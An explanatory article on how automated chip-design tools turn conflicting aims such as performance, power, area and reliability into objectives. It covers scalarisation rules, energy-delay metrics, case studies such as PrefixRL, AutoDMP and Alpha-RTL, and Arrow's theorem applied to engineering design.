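# Specifying objectives for automated chip design: conflicting aims, proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

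## What does an automated chip design tool optimise, and why do its aims conflict?

Designing a digital chip means arranging millions or billions of transistors so that they compute the right results fast enough, using little enough power and silicon area. Engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in code, and a series of electronic design automation (EDA) programs turns that code into the geometric patterns that a factory prints on the silicon. At most steps, a program can choose among a vast number of arrangements that all compute the same thing. It chooses by score, so the people who define the score determine much of what the finished chip will be like.

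An *objective* is the score that a program must raise or lower. A *constraint* is a condition that a design must meet whatever its score. For example, a design whose wires run closer together than the factory's rules allow is unacceptable, however fast it is. Often a program cannot compute the quantity that matters, or cannot do so quickly, so it optimises a *proxy metric*, which is quick to compute and tends to change with that quantity. For a chip, the quantities that matter are mainly performance, power and area (PPA), together with reliability.

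### The design flow

The flow begins with register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog. RTL specifies the registers, which are small memory elements that take a new value at each clock tick, and the logic that computes those values. An optimiser has the most freedom at this stage, where it can replace one multiplier circuit with another, let two operations share hardware, or split a long calculation into pipeline stages separated by registers. But code has no area or delay of its own, so the effect of a rewrite can be seen only after another program has turned the code into gates, a step called synthesis. *LLM-VeriPPA* (2025), a system in which a language model writes Verilog, therefore runs synthesis on each working candidate and returns the power, area and clock figures to the model whenever they miss the target.

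Logic synthesis produces the gates. As *AutoEDA* (2025) describes it, the tool translates the RTL into a graph of simple logic operations, reshapes the graph to reduce its depth and delay, and maps the result onto standard cells, the ready-made gates in the foundry's library. This produces a netlist, a list of gates and the nets that connect them. The optimiser can change the structure of the logic and the cell used for each gate. The tool can calculate total cell area from the netlist, but it can only estimate delay and power, because they depend on wires that have not been laid out yet.

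Synthesis results also depend on the clock speed that the engineer requests. *PipeRTL* (2026), which presents a method for improving a circuit's pipeline before synthesis, tested the neural-network accelerator Gemmini at eleven clock targets, from 800 to 1,800 picoseconds per cycle. At two of these targets, the original design's power and area jumped because the synthesis tool's heuristics handled the target badly. A comparison at either one alone would have overstated the new method's savings. A separate measurement after layout still showed savings in area and power.

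Physical design then gives the netlist a shape. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLayout*, divide it into five steps:

- Floorplanning sets the core's outline, the positions of the pins at the chip's edge and the regions for macros, which are large pre-designed blocks such as memories.
- Power planning lays the metal grid that supplies current to the cells.
- Placement gives every standard cell a legal position, with short wires and low congestion (crowding of wires in one region) as the aims.
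- Clock tree synthesis builds the network of buffers that carries the clock to all registers at nearly the same moment.
- Routing assigns each connection to wire segments on the metal layers, under the factory's design rules.

According to *Trinity* (2026), floorplanning involves tens to a few hundred movable blocks, while placement involves a hundred thousand to ten million cells. Although floorplanning involves fewer decisions, every later step builds on them.

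Their effect becomes measurable in stages. Right after macro placement, the figures that take little compute are geometric, chiefly half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), which estimates wire length from the box around each net's pins. Once the cells have positions, a timing tool can estimate the electrical load of the wires, and *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) reports timing and power at this point, before any routing. Global routing, a coarse plan of which wires cross which regions, gives a better estimate. *AgenticPD* (2026), an agent system that tunes the settings of the layout tools, compares all its candidates after global routing by the timing of the slowest path, and only the best one goes on to detailed routing. Its objective is therefore a proxy for the timing of the finished layout, and area and power enter only as secondary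 figures in the final evaluation.

The final figures take so long partly because the netlist keeps changing. *R2G* (2026), a collection of circuits at successive stages of the flow, tracks the buffers and clock cells that the tools insert along the way. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses vision-language models to place macros, optimises wirelength partly because final timing, power and rule violations also depend on the steps after macro placement. Many academic benchmarks also lack the technology files needed for timing and power analysis.

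Some studies run the whole flow anyway. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) took macro placements through cell placement, clock tree synthesis, routing and final optimisation in a commercial tool, and only then recorded wire length, cell area, power, timing and rule violations. These *post-route metrics* are usually the most accurate figures a design team has before manufacture, though they too are calculated. The final checks, or sign-off, confirm that the layout meets its timing requirements and the factory's rules.

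### What the measures mean

**Performance.** A processor's performance is the number of instructions it completes per second, which equals instructions per clock cycle multiplied by clock frequency. A design change can improve one factor and worsen the other. In a November 2026 post on its chip-design models, OpenAI gives the example of a change that lets a core finish an instruction in fewer cycles but makes each cycle longer. Layout tools don't change the number of instructions per cycle, so for them performance depends on whether the circuit can run at the required clock frequency.

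The measure of this is slack. A signal leaves one register at a clock tick, passes through gates and wires, and must settle at the next register slightly before the following tick:

slack = latest permissible arrival time − actual arrival time

Suppose that the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds and the receiving register needs its input 50 picoseconds early. A signal that takes 980 picoseconds then has a slack of 950 − 980 = −30 picoseconds, and the register may store a wrong value. Two summaries of slack appear in nearly every report on a layout:

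WNS = the smallest slack on the chip, or zero if no path is late

TNS = the sum of the negative slacks, taking the worst path into each register or output

Worst negative slack (WNS) shows how much longer the clock period would have to be for the design to meet timing. Total negative slack (TNS) is the accumulated lateness, which roughly indicates how much repair remains. Cheng and colleagues compared two macro placements for BlackParrot, an open-source four-core processor. One came from AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning placer, and the other from simulated annealing, a classical search by random moves. Both had a WNS of −230 picoseconds, but TNS was about −1,487 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and −3,013 nanoseconds for annealing. An objective that included only WNS would have rated the two layouts equal, even though the annealing layout had about twice the TNS.

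**Power.** Each time a gate switches, it charges or discharges the capacitance of the wire and gates that it drives. Averaged over time:

switching power = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the activity, the average number of times per cycle that the node charges. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when nothing switches, adds to this power. Activity depends on the software the chip runs, so every power figure depends on an assumed workload.

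**Area** can mean the total area of the standard cells, which synthesis and later repairs change, or the area of the die, which strongly affects cost. In *Benchmarking For Large-scale Placement and Beyond* (2003), Adya, Yildiz and colleagues observed that designers of modern application-specific chips fix the layout area, routing tracks and power lines before placement starts, and that the placer then minimises congestion and timing. Die area is a constraint in such a flow, while cell area can still be part of the objective for synthesis.

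**Reliability.** A reliable chip keeps computing correctly over its intended life, at the temperatures and voltages expected in use. Designers often specify reliability as a set of limits. In Li and colleagues' account, for example, the power grid must stay within limits on voltage loss along its wires and on electromigration, the gradual displacement of metal by current.

### Why the aims conflict

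Supply voltage affects the most aims. At a higher voltage, transistors deliver more current and charge the next gate sooner, so the clock can run faster. But switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10 per cent rise in voltage increases it by 21 per cent at the same frequency, and by 33 per cent if the frequency also rises by 10 per cent. Leakage increases too. The stronger electric fields and extra heat also age transistors and wires faster, which shortens the chip's life or forces the designer to leave a larger margin.

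A tool can fix a late path locally by enlarging gates or adding buffers to long wires, but both increase area and power. A larger gate drives its load faster, but it leaks more and presents more capacitance to the gate before it, which may then need enlarging too. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so its delay grows roughly with the square of the length. A buffer in the middle leaves two halves with about a quarter of the original delay each, which halves the wire's total delay but adds the buffer's own. On a long wire the reduction is larger than the added delay, but across a large chip the buffers add a noticeable amount of area and power.

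Placement involves a conflict between keeping wires short and leaving room to route them. Adya and colleagues describe how spreading cells apart relieves congestion in a crowded region but lengthens the wires between them. They add that techniques for better timing in many cases increase both wire length and congestion. They acknowledge that experience with particular techniques is only circumstantial evidence, and that a way to reduce congestion without longer wires may exist, but they consider the evidence strong for practical purposes. The power grid uses the same routing space. Wider supply wires lose less voltage but occupy tracks that signals could use. Cheng and colleagues built their grids to a rule that gives 18 per cent of the routing tracks to power delivery.

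Their results for Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, show how wire length and timing can conflict. In a 45-nanometre technology, the annealed placement had 15 per cent less routed wire than the human expert's, and slightly lower power (827 against 832 milliwatts) and cell area. Yet its TNS was about 2.5 times as large, and its slowest path missed the deadline by 126 picoseconds, against 88 for the expert's. The annealing program had minimised a mixture of wire length, density and congestion, with no term for timing. Clock speed is limited by the slowest paths, so reducing the total wire length does not help if the few wires on those paths are long.

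The aims do not always conflict. Adya and colleagues note that wire length and power may improve together. On BlackParrot, a commercial placer achieved the shortest wires and the lowest power of the six methods compared, and its TNS was close to the best, which was the human expert's. A mediocre design can usually be improved on several aims at once. Conflict becomes unavoidable only at the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot improve on one aim without getting worse on another. With millions of cells, nobody can be sure how far a design is from that front.

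### The tools in late 2026

Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, commercial products that have been in use for several years, tune the flow by trying out settings of the design tools and learning from earlier runs. Li and colleagues point out that such systems still typically depend on objectives that engineers write by hand. Synopsys counts more than 100 production tape-outs (designs sent for manufacture) with DSO.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, and its best reported result for customers is a 25 per cent reduction in power.

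AlphaChip handles only macro placement, and according to the same article it produced layouts for three generations of Google's AI processors. Its advantage over older methods is disputed. Cheng and colleagues concluded that human experts and annealing still did better with far less computing, although AlphaChip had the better TNS in six of nine comparisons with annealing.

Language models have moved the search to an earlier stage of design, the RTL. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that Broadcom worked mainly on the chip's physical design and manufacture. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team to get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The November post also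 gives the team's estimate that changes proposed by OpenAI's models cut standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit and 10 per cent in the matrix unit. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* had earlier reported figures from OpenAI's conference talk of 10 per cent for the matrix units and 8 per cent for the SIMD units, which do vector work. The two accounts may cover different blocks. One redesigned multiplier took about 15 per cent less area in synthesis and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI gives neither its power nor the clock speed it can sustain, so the apparent gain in both area and speed is uncertain.

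Engineers still choose the goals of all these systems. Igor Markov, a researcher in design automation, told Tom's Hardware that anyone who asks a model for the best chip without formally specifying what "best" means will "play whack-a-mole" with the results.

A specification has to define how performance, power and area (PPA) are combined, as OpenAI's results for the chipmaker AMD illustrate. OpenAI reports a PPA improvement of "up to 14%" on AMD's flagship graphics processor, over heavily optimised baselines, and single-digit gains on key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, which it says AMD verified. OpenAI also says AMD included some of the graphics changes in a design it sent for manufacture. But OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the three measures were combined into one percentage. If the 14% refers to performance divided by the product of power and area, it could come from an improvement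 of about 4.5% on each measure, a 14% gain in performance alone, or a larger gain in performance with a rise in power.

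## How are conflicting aims turned into one objective?

A figure such as OpenAI's "up to 14%" depends on a *scalarisation*, a rule that turns several measurements into one number. An optimiser needs such a rule to choose between two designs when each is better on a different measure. Two rules can select different designs from the same measurements, and some rules cannot select certain good designs under any settings.

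### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some designs can be compared without a rule for combining the aims. Design X *dominates* design Y if X is at least as good on every aim and strictly better on at least one. Anyone who cares only about those aims would prefer X. The designs on the Pareto front are those that no other available design dominates.

Suppose that an engineer has three versions of a circuit and wants low delay (in nanoseconds) and low power (in milliwatts):

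- A = (1, 4), which is fast but uses the most power
- B = (2.6, 2.6), which lies in between
- C = (4, 1), which is slow but uses the least power

Switching from any of these versions to another improves one measure and worsens the other, so all three are on the front. A fourth version at (3, 3) would not be on the front, because B has less delay and uses less power.

Which versions are on the front depends on which aims the engineer counts. If the version at (3, 3) also had the smallest area, and area counted, no other version would dominate it. Each added aim gives a version another way to avoid being dominated, so with many aims a large share of the versions is on the front and the engineer can rank few pairs by dominance. Dominance also gives no way to choose among A, B and C.

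### Rules that score one design

**Weighted sum.** The most common rule multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results:

score = w × delay + (1 − w) × power

The lowest score wins. With both weights above zero, a dominated design can never win, because the design that dominates it has a lower sum. But a design can lose at every weight even if no other design dominates it, as B does in the example. A scores 4 − 3w, C scores 1 + 3w, and B scores 2.6 at every weight. A has the lowest score when w is above 0.5, and C does when w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 they tie at 2.5, so the better of the two never scores more than 2.5, and no weight selects B.

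On a plot of power against delay, designs with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and lines closer to the origin have lower scores. The line through A and C passes through (2.5, 2.5), and B lies just beyond it, so A or C scores lower than B whatever the weights. Weighted sums miss every design in such a hollow of the front. If B were at (2.4, 2.4), it would have the lowest score for weights between about 0.47 and 0.53.

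This can mislead an engineer who adjusts the weight to find a compromise. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from C to A, which cuts delay by three quarters and quadruples power. The engineer might conclude that no compromise exists, although B is one.

Weights also depend on units. At w = 0.5, one nanosecond counts as much as one milliwatt. If someone records delay in picoseconds and doesn't change the weights, delay counts a thousand times as much, and A wins at almost every weight. So design teams usually divide each measure by a reference value first, which makes the reference value part of the objective.

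**A cap on the other aims.** The ε-constraint method optimises one aim and turns the others into constraints:

minimise power, subject to delay ≤ ε

With ε = 3, C is too slow and B uses less power than A, so the method selects B. It does the same for any cap of at least 2.6 but below 4. A cap of at least 1 but below 2.6 selects A, a cap of 4 or more selects C, and no design meets a cap below 1. The method can select every design on the front, because if the engineer sets the cap at a design's delay, any other design that met the cap with less power would dominate it.

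Chip designers already work this way when they fix a clock target and then minimise area or power. However, the method rejects any design that misses the cap, even slightly. Under a cap of 3, a design with a delay of 3.01 and a power of 0.5 loses to B, although most engineers would at least want to know about it. Reducing delay further below the cap also doesn't improve a design's ranking, so a design at (2.9, 2.6) ties with B, and the engineer needs a second rule to discard it.

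**The Chebyshev rule.** This rule sets a target for each aim and scores a design by its worst weighted shortfall:

score = max [ w₁ × (delay − target delay), w₂ × (power − target power) ]

With both targets at zero, which no circuit can reach, and both weights at 1, A and C score 4 and B scores 2.6, so B wins. It still wins whenever delay has between about 39 and 61 per cent of the total weight. Like the cap, the rule can select any design on the front. If each weight is the inverse of a design's shortfall on that aim, the design scores 1, and another design could score lower only by being better on every aim.

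The rule's weakness is that it counts only the worst shortfall. A design at (2.6, 1.5) would score 2.6, the same as B, despite using 42 per cent less power. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum to the score breaks such ties in favour of the better design.

**Products.** A product uses exponents instead of weights:

score = delayᵃ × powerᵇ

A weighted product is convenient because the choice of units doesn't affect how it ranks designs. Changing from nanoseconds to picoseconds, for example, multiplies every score by the same factor. With both exponents at 1, equal percentage changes in power and delay also count equally, so halving the delay exactly compensates for doubling the power.

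But a product is no better than a weighted sum at finding compromises. With both exponents at 1, A and C score 4 and B scores 6.76, and B does not win with any other positive exponents either. Any design that minimises a product also minimises some weighted sum. The curve of equal product through that design bows towards the origin, and all other designs lie on or beyond it. They therefore all lie on the far side of the curve's tangent at that design, and this tangent corresponds to a weighted sum.

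### Scoring a set of designs

A search can also put off choosing a trade-off and look for a good Pareto front. It then needs a score for a whole set of designs. A standard one is *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the set dominates, up to a reference point that is worse than all the designs. This size is an area for two aims and a volume for three.

With the reference point at (5, 5), A and C together dominate an area of 7, and adding B raises this to 8.96. Only B covers 1.96 of that total, while A and C each cover 1.6 that no other design does. Hypervolume thus rewards B, the compromise that weighted sums and products miss. Any new design within the reference point's bounds increases the hypervolume unless an existing design equals or dominates it.

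The reference point affects how much the extreme designs count. If it moves to (10, 10), B still adds 1.96, but A and C now add 9.6 each. A search that can keep only two designs would then keep A and C, whereas with the reference at (5, 5) it would keep B and one of the others. The scale chosen for each axis also matters, because it determines how the reference point compares with the designs. Once the search has finished, someone still has to select one design from the front.

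### Energy and delay in one figure

Processor designers have debated for decades which product of metrics to use. *Low-Power Processor Design* (Gonzalez, 1997) explains that power alone is a poor measure of efficiency because slowing the clock reduces it. Slowing the clock doesn't reduce energy per operation, because at half the clock rate the chip draws half the power for twice as long. But lowering the supply voltage reduces energy and slows the circuit, so the lowest-energy design may be too slow to be useful. *Energy dissipation in general purpose microprocessors* (Gonzalez and Horowitz, 1996) therefore compares processors by energy × delay.

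The choice of objective can reverse a ranking of designs. Gonzalez lists the power and SPEC92 benchmark score, a measure of speed, for six processors of the 1990s. Score per watt corresponds to the inverse of energy per operation, score² per watt to the inverse of energy × delay, and score³ per watt to the inverse of energy × delay².

| Processor | Score | Power (W) | Score/W | Score²/W | Score³/W (thousands) |
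|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC 21164 | 426 | 50 | 8.5 | 3,630 | 1,546 |
| UltraSPARC | 305 | 30 | 10.2 | 3,101 | 946 |
| P6 | 175 | 15 | 11.7 | 2,042 | 357 |
| R4600 | 97 | 5.5 | 17.6 | 1,710 | 166 |
| R4200 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 23.6 | 1,003 | 43 |
| PowerPC 603 | 80 | 3 | 26.7 | 2,133 | 171 |

The DEC 21164 is the least efficient of the six processors by score per watt and the most efficient by the other two measures. The processors were made with different manufacturing processes, but the 21164 still ranks first by score² per watt after Gonzalez adjusts for this.

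A good reason for preferring one exponent to another comes from the supply voltage. An engineer can often change the voltage after the circuit is finished, so a comparison of circuits should not depend on the voltage at which someone happened to measure them. In the simplest model, energy per operation is proportional to V² and delay to 1/V. Then:

energy × delay ∝ V² × 1/V = V

energy × delay² ∝ V² × 1/V² = constant

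Reducing the voltage by 20 per cent multiplies energy by 0.64 and delay by 1.25. Energy × delay therefore falls by 20 per cent without any improvement to the circuit, while energy × delay² stays the same.

Suppose that a circuit's energy use is proportional to the square of its voltage, and its delay is inversely proportional to its voltage. Circuit R uses 4 units of energy with a delay of 1, and circuit S uses 1.5 units with a delay of 2. S has the lower energy × delay, at 3 against 4. But at half its original voltage, R uses 1 unit of energy with a delay of 2, so it is as fast as S and uses a third less energy. Energy × delay² is lower for R at either voltage, at 4 against 6 for S. Martin, Nyströem and Penzes prove in *ET^2* that, under these scaling assumptions, a circuit with the best energy × delay² also has the best energy and delay, in the sense that adjusting the voltage can trade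 one for the other.

The assumptions hold only when the supply voltage is far above the transistors' threshold voltage, below which they are nominally off. Gonzalez uses a fuller model:

delay = K × V / (V − Vth)^α

Here Vth is the threshold voltage and K is a constant of the technology. The exponent α is 2 for transistors without velocity saturation, an effect in which charge carriers approach a top speed, so extra voltage adds less current. For a typical 0.25-micrometre process of the time, α was 1.3 to 1.5. If V is much larger than Vth and α is 2, delay is proportional to 1/V, as in the simple model.

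Closer to the threshold, delay rises much faster as the voltage falls. Gonzalez found in simulations that energy × delay stays within a factor of two between 1.5 and 6 times the threshold voltage. His formula with α = 2 gives the same result, with the product lowest at three times the threshold, twice as high at 1.5 times and 28 per cent higher at six times. By the same formula, energy × delay² varies by a factor of nearly 40 over this range. Energy × delay therefore depends less on voltage here than energy × delay² does, which is the opposite of what the simple model predicts.

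Zyuban (2002), in *Unified Architecture Level Energy-Efficiency Metric*, replaces the fixed exponent with one that engineers can measure. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in voltage increases energy per instruction by Ev per cent and the maximum clock rate by Fv per cent. Then energy × delayⁿ does not respond to small voltage changes if

n = Ev / Fv

Ev is usually close to 2. With Ev at 2, n is 2 when Fv is 1, and 1 when Fv is 2. If speed responds weakly to voltage and Fv is only 0.5, n is 4. At a supply voltage three times the threshold voltage, Gonzalez's delay formula gives n = 1 for α = 2 and about 2.1 for α = 1.3, so no single exponent suits every technology.

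The choice of exponent can determine whether a feature is worth adding to a processor. Zyuban considers a bypass, a shortcut that carries a result directly to a later instruction. It increases energy per instruction by 5 per cent and the delay of the critical path by 2 per cent. With Ev = Fv = 2, the bypass is worthwhile only if the processor completes at least 7 per cent more instructions per cycle. With Fv = 1, the threshold falls to 4.5 per cent, so a bypass that gained 6 per cent would be worthwhile only with the lower exponent.

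Zyuban derived the same formula for this criterion from two constrained problems, minimising power at a required performance and maximising performance within a power budget. The product compares two designs as if engineers had adjusted their voltages to give them the same speed or the same power. This justifies the exponent, whereas an arbitrary product of measurements has no such justification. But the derivation covers only small changes to a design. It also assumes that engineers can adjust the voltage, so it does not justify the exponent for a block that must run at a fixed voltage shared with the rest of the chip.

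An optimiser that can change the voltage should not simply minimise energy × delay. Gonzalez and Horowitz (1997) modelled the choice of supply and threshold voltages and found that, for a 0.25-micrometre process, the product was lowest at a supply of only 250 millivolts. In his thesis, Gonzalez shows that uncertainty in the two voltages removes much of the predicted gain, and that achieving the rest may reduce performance by a factor of three. Minimising energy × delay does not guarantee a minimum speed, so a designer who needs one has to add it as a constraint.

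### PrefixRL: a sweep of weights

Published chip optimisers mostly combine several of these rules. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) used weighted sums to design adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. Each column of an addition can produce a carry that changes the columns to its left. The smallest adder passes the carry along one column at a time, which is slow. A parallel prefix adder combines groups of columns in advance, which takes more logic but produces the distant carries sooner. A graph describes which groups it combines, and a 32-bit adder has up to 2^465 possible graphs.

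The NVIDIA team trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and reward, to improve a graph by adding or deleting one node at a time. After each change, an open-source tool synthesised the circuit at four delay targets, and the system interpolated a curve of area against delay. It then took the point on the curve with the best value of

w_area × area + w_delay × delay

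The reward was how much area and delay fell from the best point before the change to the best point after it. The network predicted future gains in area and delay separately and applied the weights only when choosing its next move. Roy and colleagues explain that a single combined score is hard to learn from because very different graphs can improve it equally, depending on whether area or delay improved.

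The team trained agents with 15 different weights to cover the trade-off from small adders to fast ones. Because area and delay have different units, the team also multiplied area by 0.001 and delay by 10. At equal weights, one unit of delay therefore counted as much as 10,000 units of area. They chose these constants so that the designs would span the range of existing adders. They used the weights to explore the trade-off, so they did not have to justify any one weight as correct.

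The agents' designs dominated all the earlier designs in the comparison. At equal delay, the 32-bit adders saved 2 to 8 per cent of the area over most of the range and up to 16.0 per cent, at a delay of 0.293 nanoseconds. The 64-bit adders saved 12 to 20 per cent in the middle of the curve and up to 30.2 per cent, at 0.347 nanoseconds. Seven of the adders also went through a commercial tool with an 8-nanometre cell library. They had lower area and delay than the tool's own adders at all but the tightest of 12 delay targets, although the agents had trained only with the open-source tool and a 45-nanometre library.

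Sweeping the weights cannot target a design like B. The final comparison partly makes up for this, because the team synthesised each adder at 40 delay targets and built the front from all the results. An adder found with one weight could therefore fill a gap elsewhere on the front.

The accuracy of the measurements mattered at least as much as the rule for combining them. The team also trained agents on a simple formula that counted one unit of area per node and estimated delay from the number of nodes that each node drives. By that formula, the agents' 32-bit adders dominated those from simulated annealing, with 11.7 per cent less area at the lowest delay. But after synthesis, an adder structure published in 1960 could achieve lower delay with less area than the agents' adders. Training on synthesis results avoided this problem but was slow. Processing one 64-bit circuit took about 36 seconds,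 and a training run took about five days even with 192 synthesis processes running in parallel. Roy and colleagues left power out because simulating it would have taken too much computing time.

### AutoDMP: a search for the front

*AutoDMP* (Agnesina, Rajvanshi and colleagues, 2023) places macros and standard cells together by running DREAMPlace, an existing placer that uses graphics processors, with many different settings. It records three proxies for each placement: estimated wire length, cell density, and congestion in the most crowded tenth of the layout. AlphaChip's reward is a weighted sum of similar measures, but AutoDMP's main search does not combine its proxies this way. Agnesina and colleagues argue that trying many different weights takes time and may give worse results, because it is hard to predict how a given set of weights will affect the finished chip's PPA.

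AutoDMP instead uses a form of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide what to try next. The particular method, a multi-objective tree-structured Parzen estimator, works as follows:

1. It runs the placer with a number of random settings.
2. It divides the results into good and poor ones according to their position relative to the current Pareto front.
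3. It estimates two probability distributions, one for the settings that led to good results and one for those that led to poor results.
4. It draws new candidates from the good distribution and tries the one that is most probable under the good distribution relative to the poor one.
5. It adds the result and repeats the process.

The search covers 16 settings and produces 1,000 placements per design, with 16 running at a time on four graphics processors. This took between 1 hour 20 minutes and 3 hours 30 minutes for the circuits tested. The front can contain many nearly identical placements, so AutoDMP groups them into five clusters by their three proxy values. It then runs the placement with the shortest wires from each cluster through a commercial tool for timing optimisation and routing.

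This procedure still uses weights. In each run, DREAMPlace minimises a weighted sum, wire length plus a multiplier times a density penalty, and gradually enforces the density constraint by raising the multiplier until the cells no longer overlap. When Agnesina and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, the upper limit on how fast the multiplier could grow had by far the largest effect on wire length. Varying it gave wire length a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 27 per cent, while no other setting exceeded 7 per cent. The search therefore tunes the weighting inside the placer, along with other settings, and judges the results by dominance. Candidate selection also favours wire length, because wire length determines which placement represents each cluster.

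Searching for a Pareto front lets designers add an aim without choosing a new weight. In *GOALPlace*, Agnesina, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth measure to AutoDMP: the distance between a placement's distribution of cell densities and a target taken from finished layouts. They reported that this gave much better candidates for the commercial tool.

### Alpha-RTL: a product behind a gate

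Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, started from Verilog code and combined a constraint, a product and a weighted sum. Their system uses Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and continues to train it on the one circuit that it is trying to improve. A candidate must first compile and then pass a simulation against a set of tests. Only then does a synthesis tool measure its area, delay and power. The reward is

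reward = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (reference product / candidate product)

where each product is area × delay × power and the reference is a human-written version of the circuit. A candidate that fails the simulation gets at most 0.1, and one that passes gets more than 1.1, so no saving in area or power can compensate for a failed test. A working design that only matches the reference gets 11.1. Halving the product raises the reward to 21.1, and halving it again raises it to 41.1, which makes large improvements increasingly valuable.

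The RTLLM v2.0 benchmark contains 49 small designs. Alpha-RTL produced working versions of 48. On the 44 that all four compared systems completed, it reduced the product by 65.1 per cent, while REvolution, the best published competitor, reduced it by 26.1 per cent. Spread evenly over the three factors, these reductions are equivalent to about 30 and 10 per cent on each. The 65.1 and 26.1 per cent figures are geometric means, which give much weight to a few very large reductions. The arithmetic means are 47 per cent for Alpha-RTL and 19 per cent for REvolution.

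The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Alpha-RTL and its competitors used different language models, and Alpha-RTL's results come from a single random seed. On a unit of the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor with published code, the team left out power and reported a 59.4 per cent reduction in area × delay. This figure came from the best of several development runs, whose rewards ranged from 15.6 to 25.7, equivalent under the reward formula to reductions of 31 to 59 per cent.

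The benchmark also exposed a weakness of multiplying metrics into one score. For a few very small designs, the timing tool reported a delay of 0 picoseconds, so the score depended on area alone. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation, though it affected all the compared systems.

Even with accurate measurements, the meaning of area × delay × power depends on the clock speed used to calculate power. If the tool calculates power at each circuit's own maximum speed, delay × power is the energy of one operation, so the objective becomes area × energy and no longer rewards speed. If the tool uses the same clock speed for every candidate, a shorter delay improves the score.

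## Is there a correct way to weigh the aims?

A score can have a precise meaning and still weigh the aims badly. In Alpha-RTL's product, a 10 per cent cut in area counts exactly as much as a 10 per cent cut in delay, which may suit one chip and not another. Since the 1990s, researchers in engineering design have argued about whether any general rule for combining aims is rational, and much of the argument concerns a theorem about voting.

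### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how to combine several people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. An obvious method is to compare the options in pairs and let the majority decide each pair. This can fail, and it fails in the same way if criteria take the place of people. Suppose that three criteria rank three chip designs as follows, best first:

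- delay: X, Y, Z
- power: Y, Z, X
- area: Z, X, Y

Design X beats design Y on delay and area, Y beats design Z on delay and power, and Z beats X on power and area. The rule "better on most criteria" therefore selects none of them, because each design loses to another.

Arrow proved that no other method avoids all such defects. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, restated his conditions for design criteria. In the standard form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), but with criteria as the voters, they are:

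- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the criteria produce.
- **Ordering:** the result ranks all the designs from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion puts X above Y, so does the rule.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always gets its way.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria order X and Y, and not on any other design.

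With three or more designs, no rule meets all five conditions. The theorem assumes that each criterion only ranks the designs. The rule can use the fact that X is faster than Y, but not how much faster, and it cannot compare a gain in speed with a loss in power.

### Hazelrigg's case

According to Jacobs and colleagues, George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that the theorem makes some common design methods logically inconsistent. One was quality function deployment (QFD), which *Methodological problems in QFD and directions for future development* (van de Poel, 2007) describes in detail. In QFD, a company lists its customers' demands and gives each a weight. It then rates how strongly each engineering characteristic affects each demand, often with the numbers 9, 3 and 1. To see which characteristics matter most, it multiplies each characteristic's ratings by the demands' weights and adds the results.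 Hazelrigg objected that customers' rankings may not combine into a consistent group ranking, so the group as a whole has no "customer satisfaction" for the method to raise.

Hazelrigg (2007), in *Continuous Improvement Processes*, gives an example in which three engineers vote on three changes to a product. Each change passes by two votes to one, yet all three engineers prefer the original product to the final one. The outcome also depends on the order of the proposals. If someone proposes the second change first, the group rejects it and adopts only one change in the end.

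Hazelrigg's example is about people, but a program that counts criteria can make the same mistake. Suppose it accepts any change that improves at least two of delay, power and area. One change cuts delay and power by 1 per cent each and adds 5 per cent to area. A second cuts power and area by 1 per cent each and adds 5 per cent to delay, and a third cuts area and delay by 1 per cent each and adds 5 per cent to power. The program accepts all three, and the design ends up about 3 per cent worse on every measure.

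Hazelrigg recommends comparing each change with a fixed baseline as well as with the current design. This would have stopped the program at the third change at the latest. But he thinks that only a single decision-maker, a "dictator", can make the choices fully consistent, and then the product improves only by that person's judgement. Having a dictator settles whose judgement counts, but that person still has to weigh delay against power.

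### The reply and the answer to it

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has only indirect application to engineering design. They argued that even when many people take part in a decision, the task is still to combine engineering criteria, which differ from voters. Engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference across criteria, which Arrow's framework does not allow. Engineering criteria also rank designs in orderly ways. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, quotes their observation that nearly all requirements take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better.

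Scott and Antonsson thus reject the theorem's premises that the rule can use only rankings and that it must handle every combination of them. They keep the condition that no single criterion may always determine the result, because even a manager with the final say considers several criteria.

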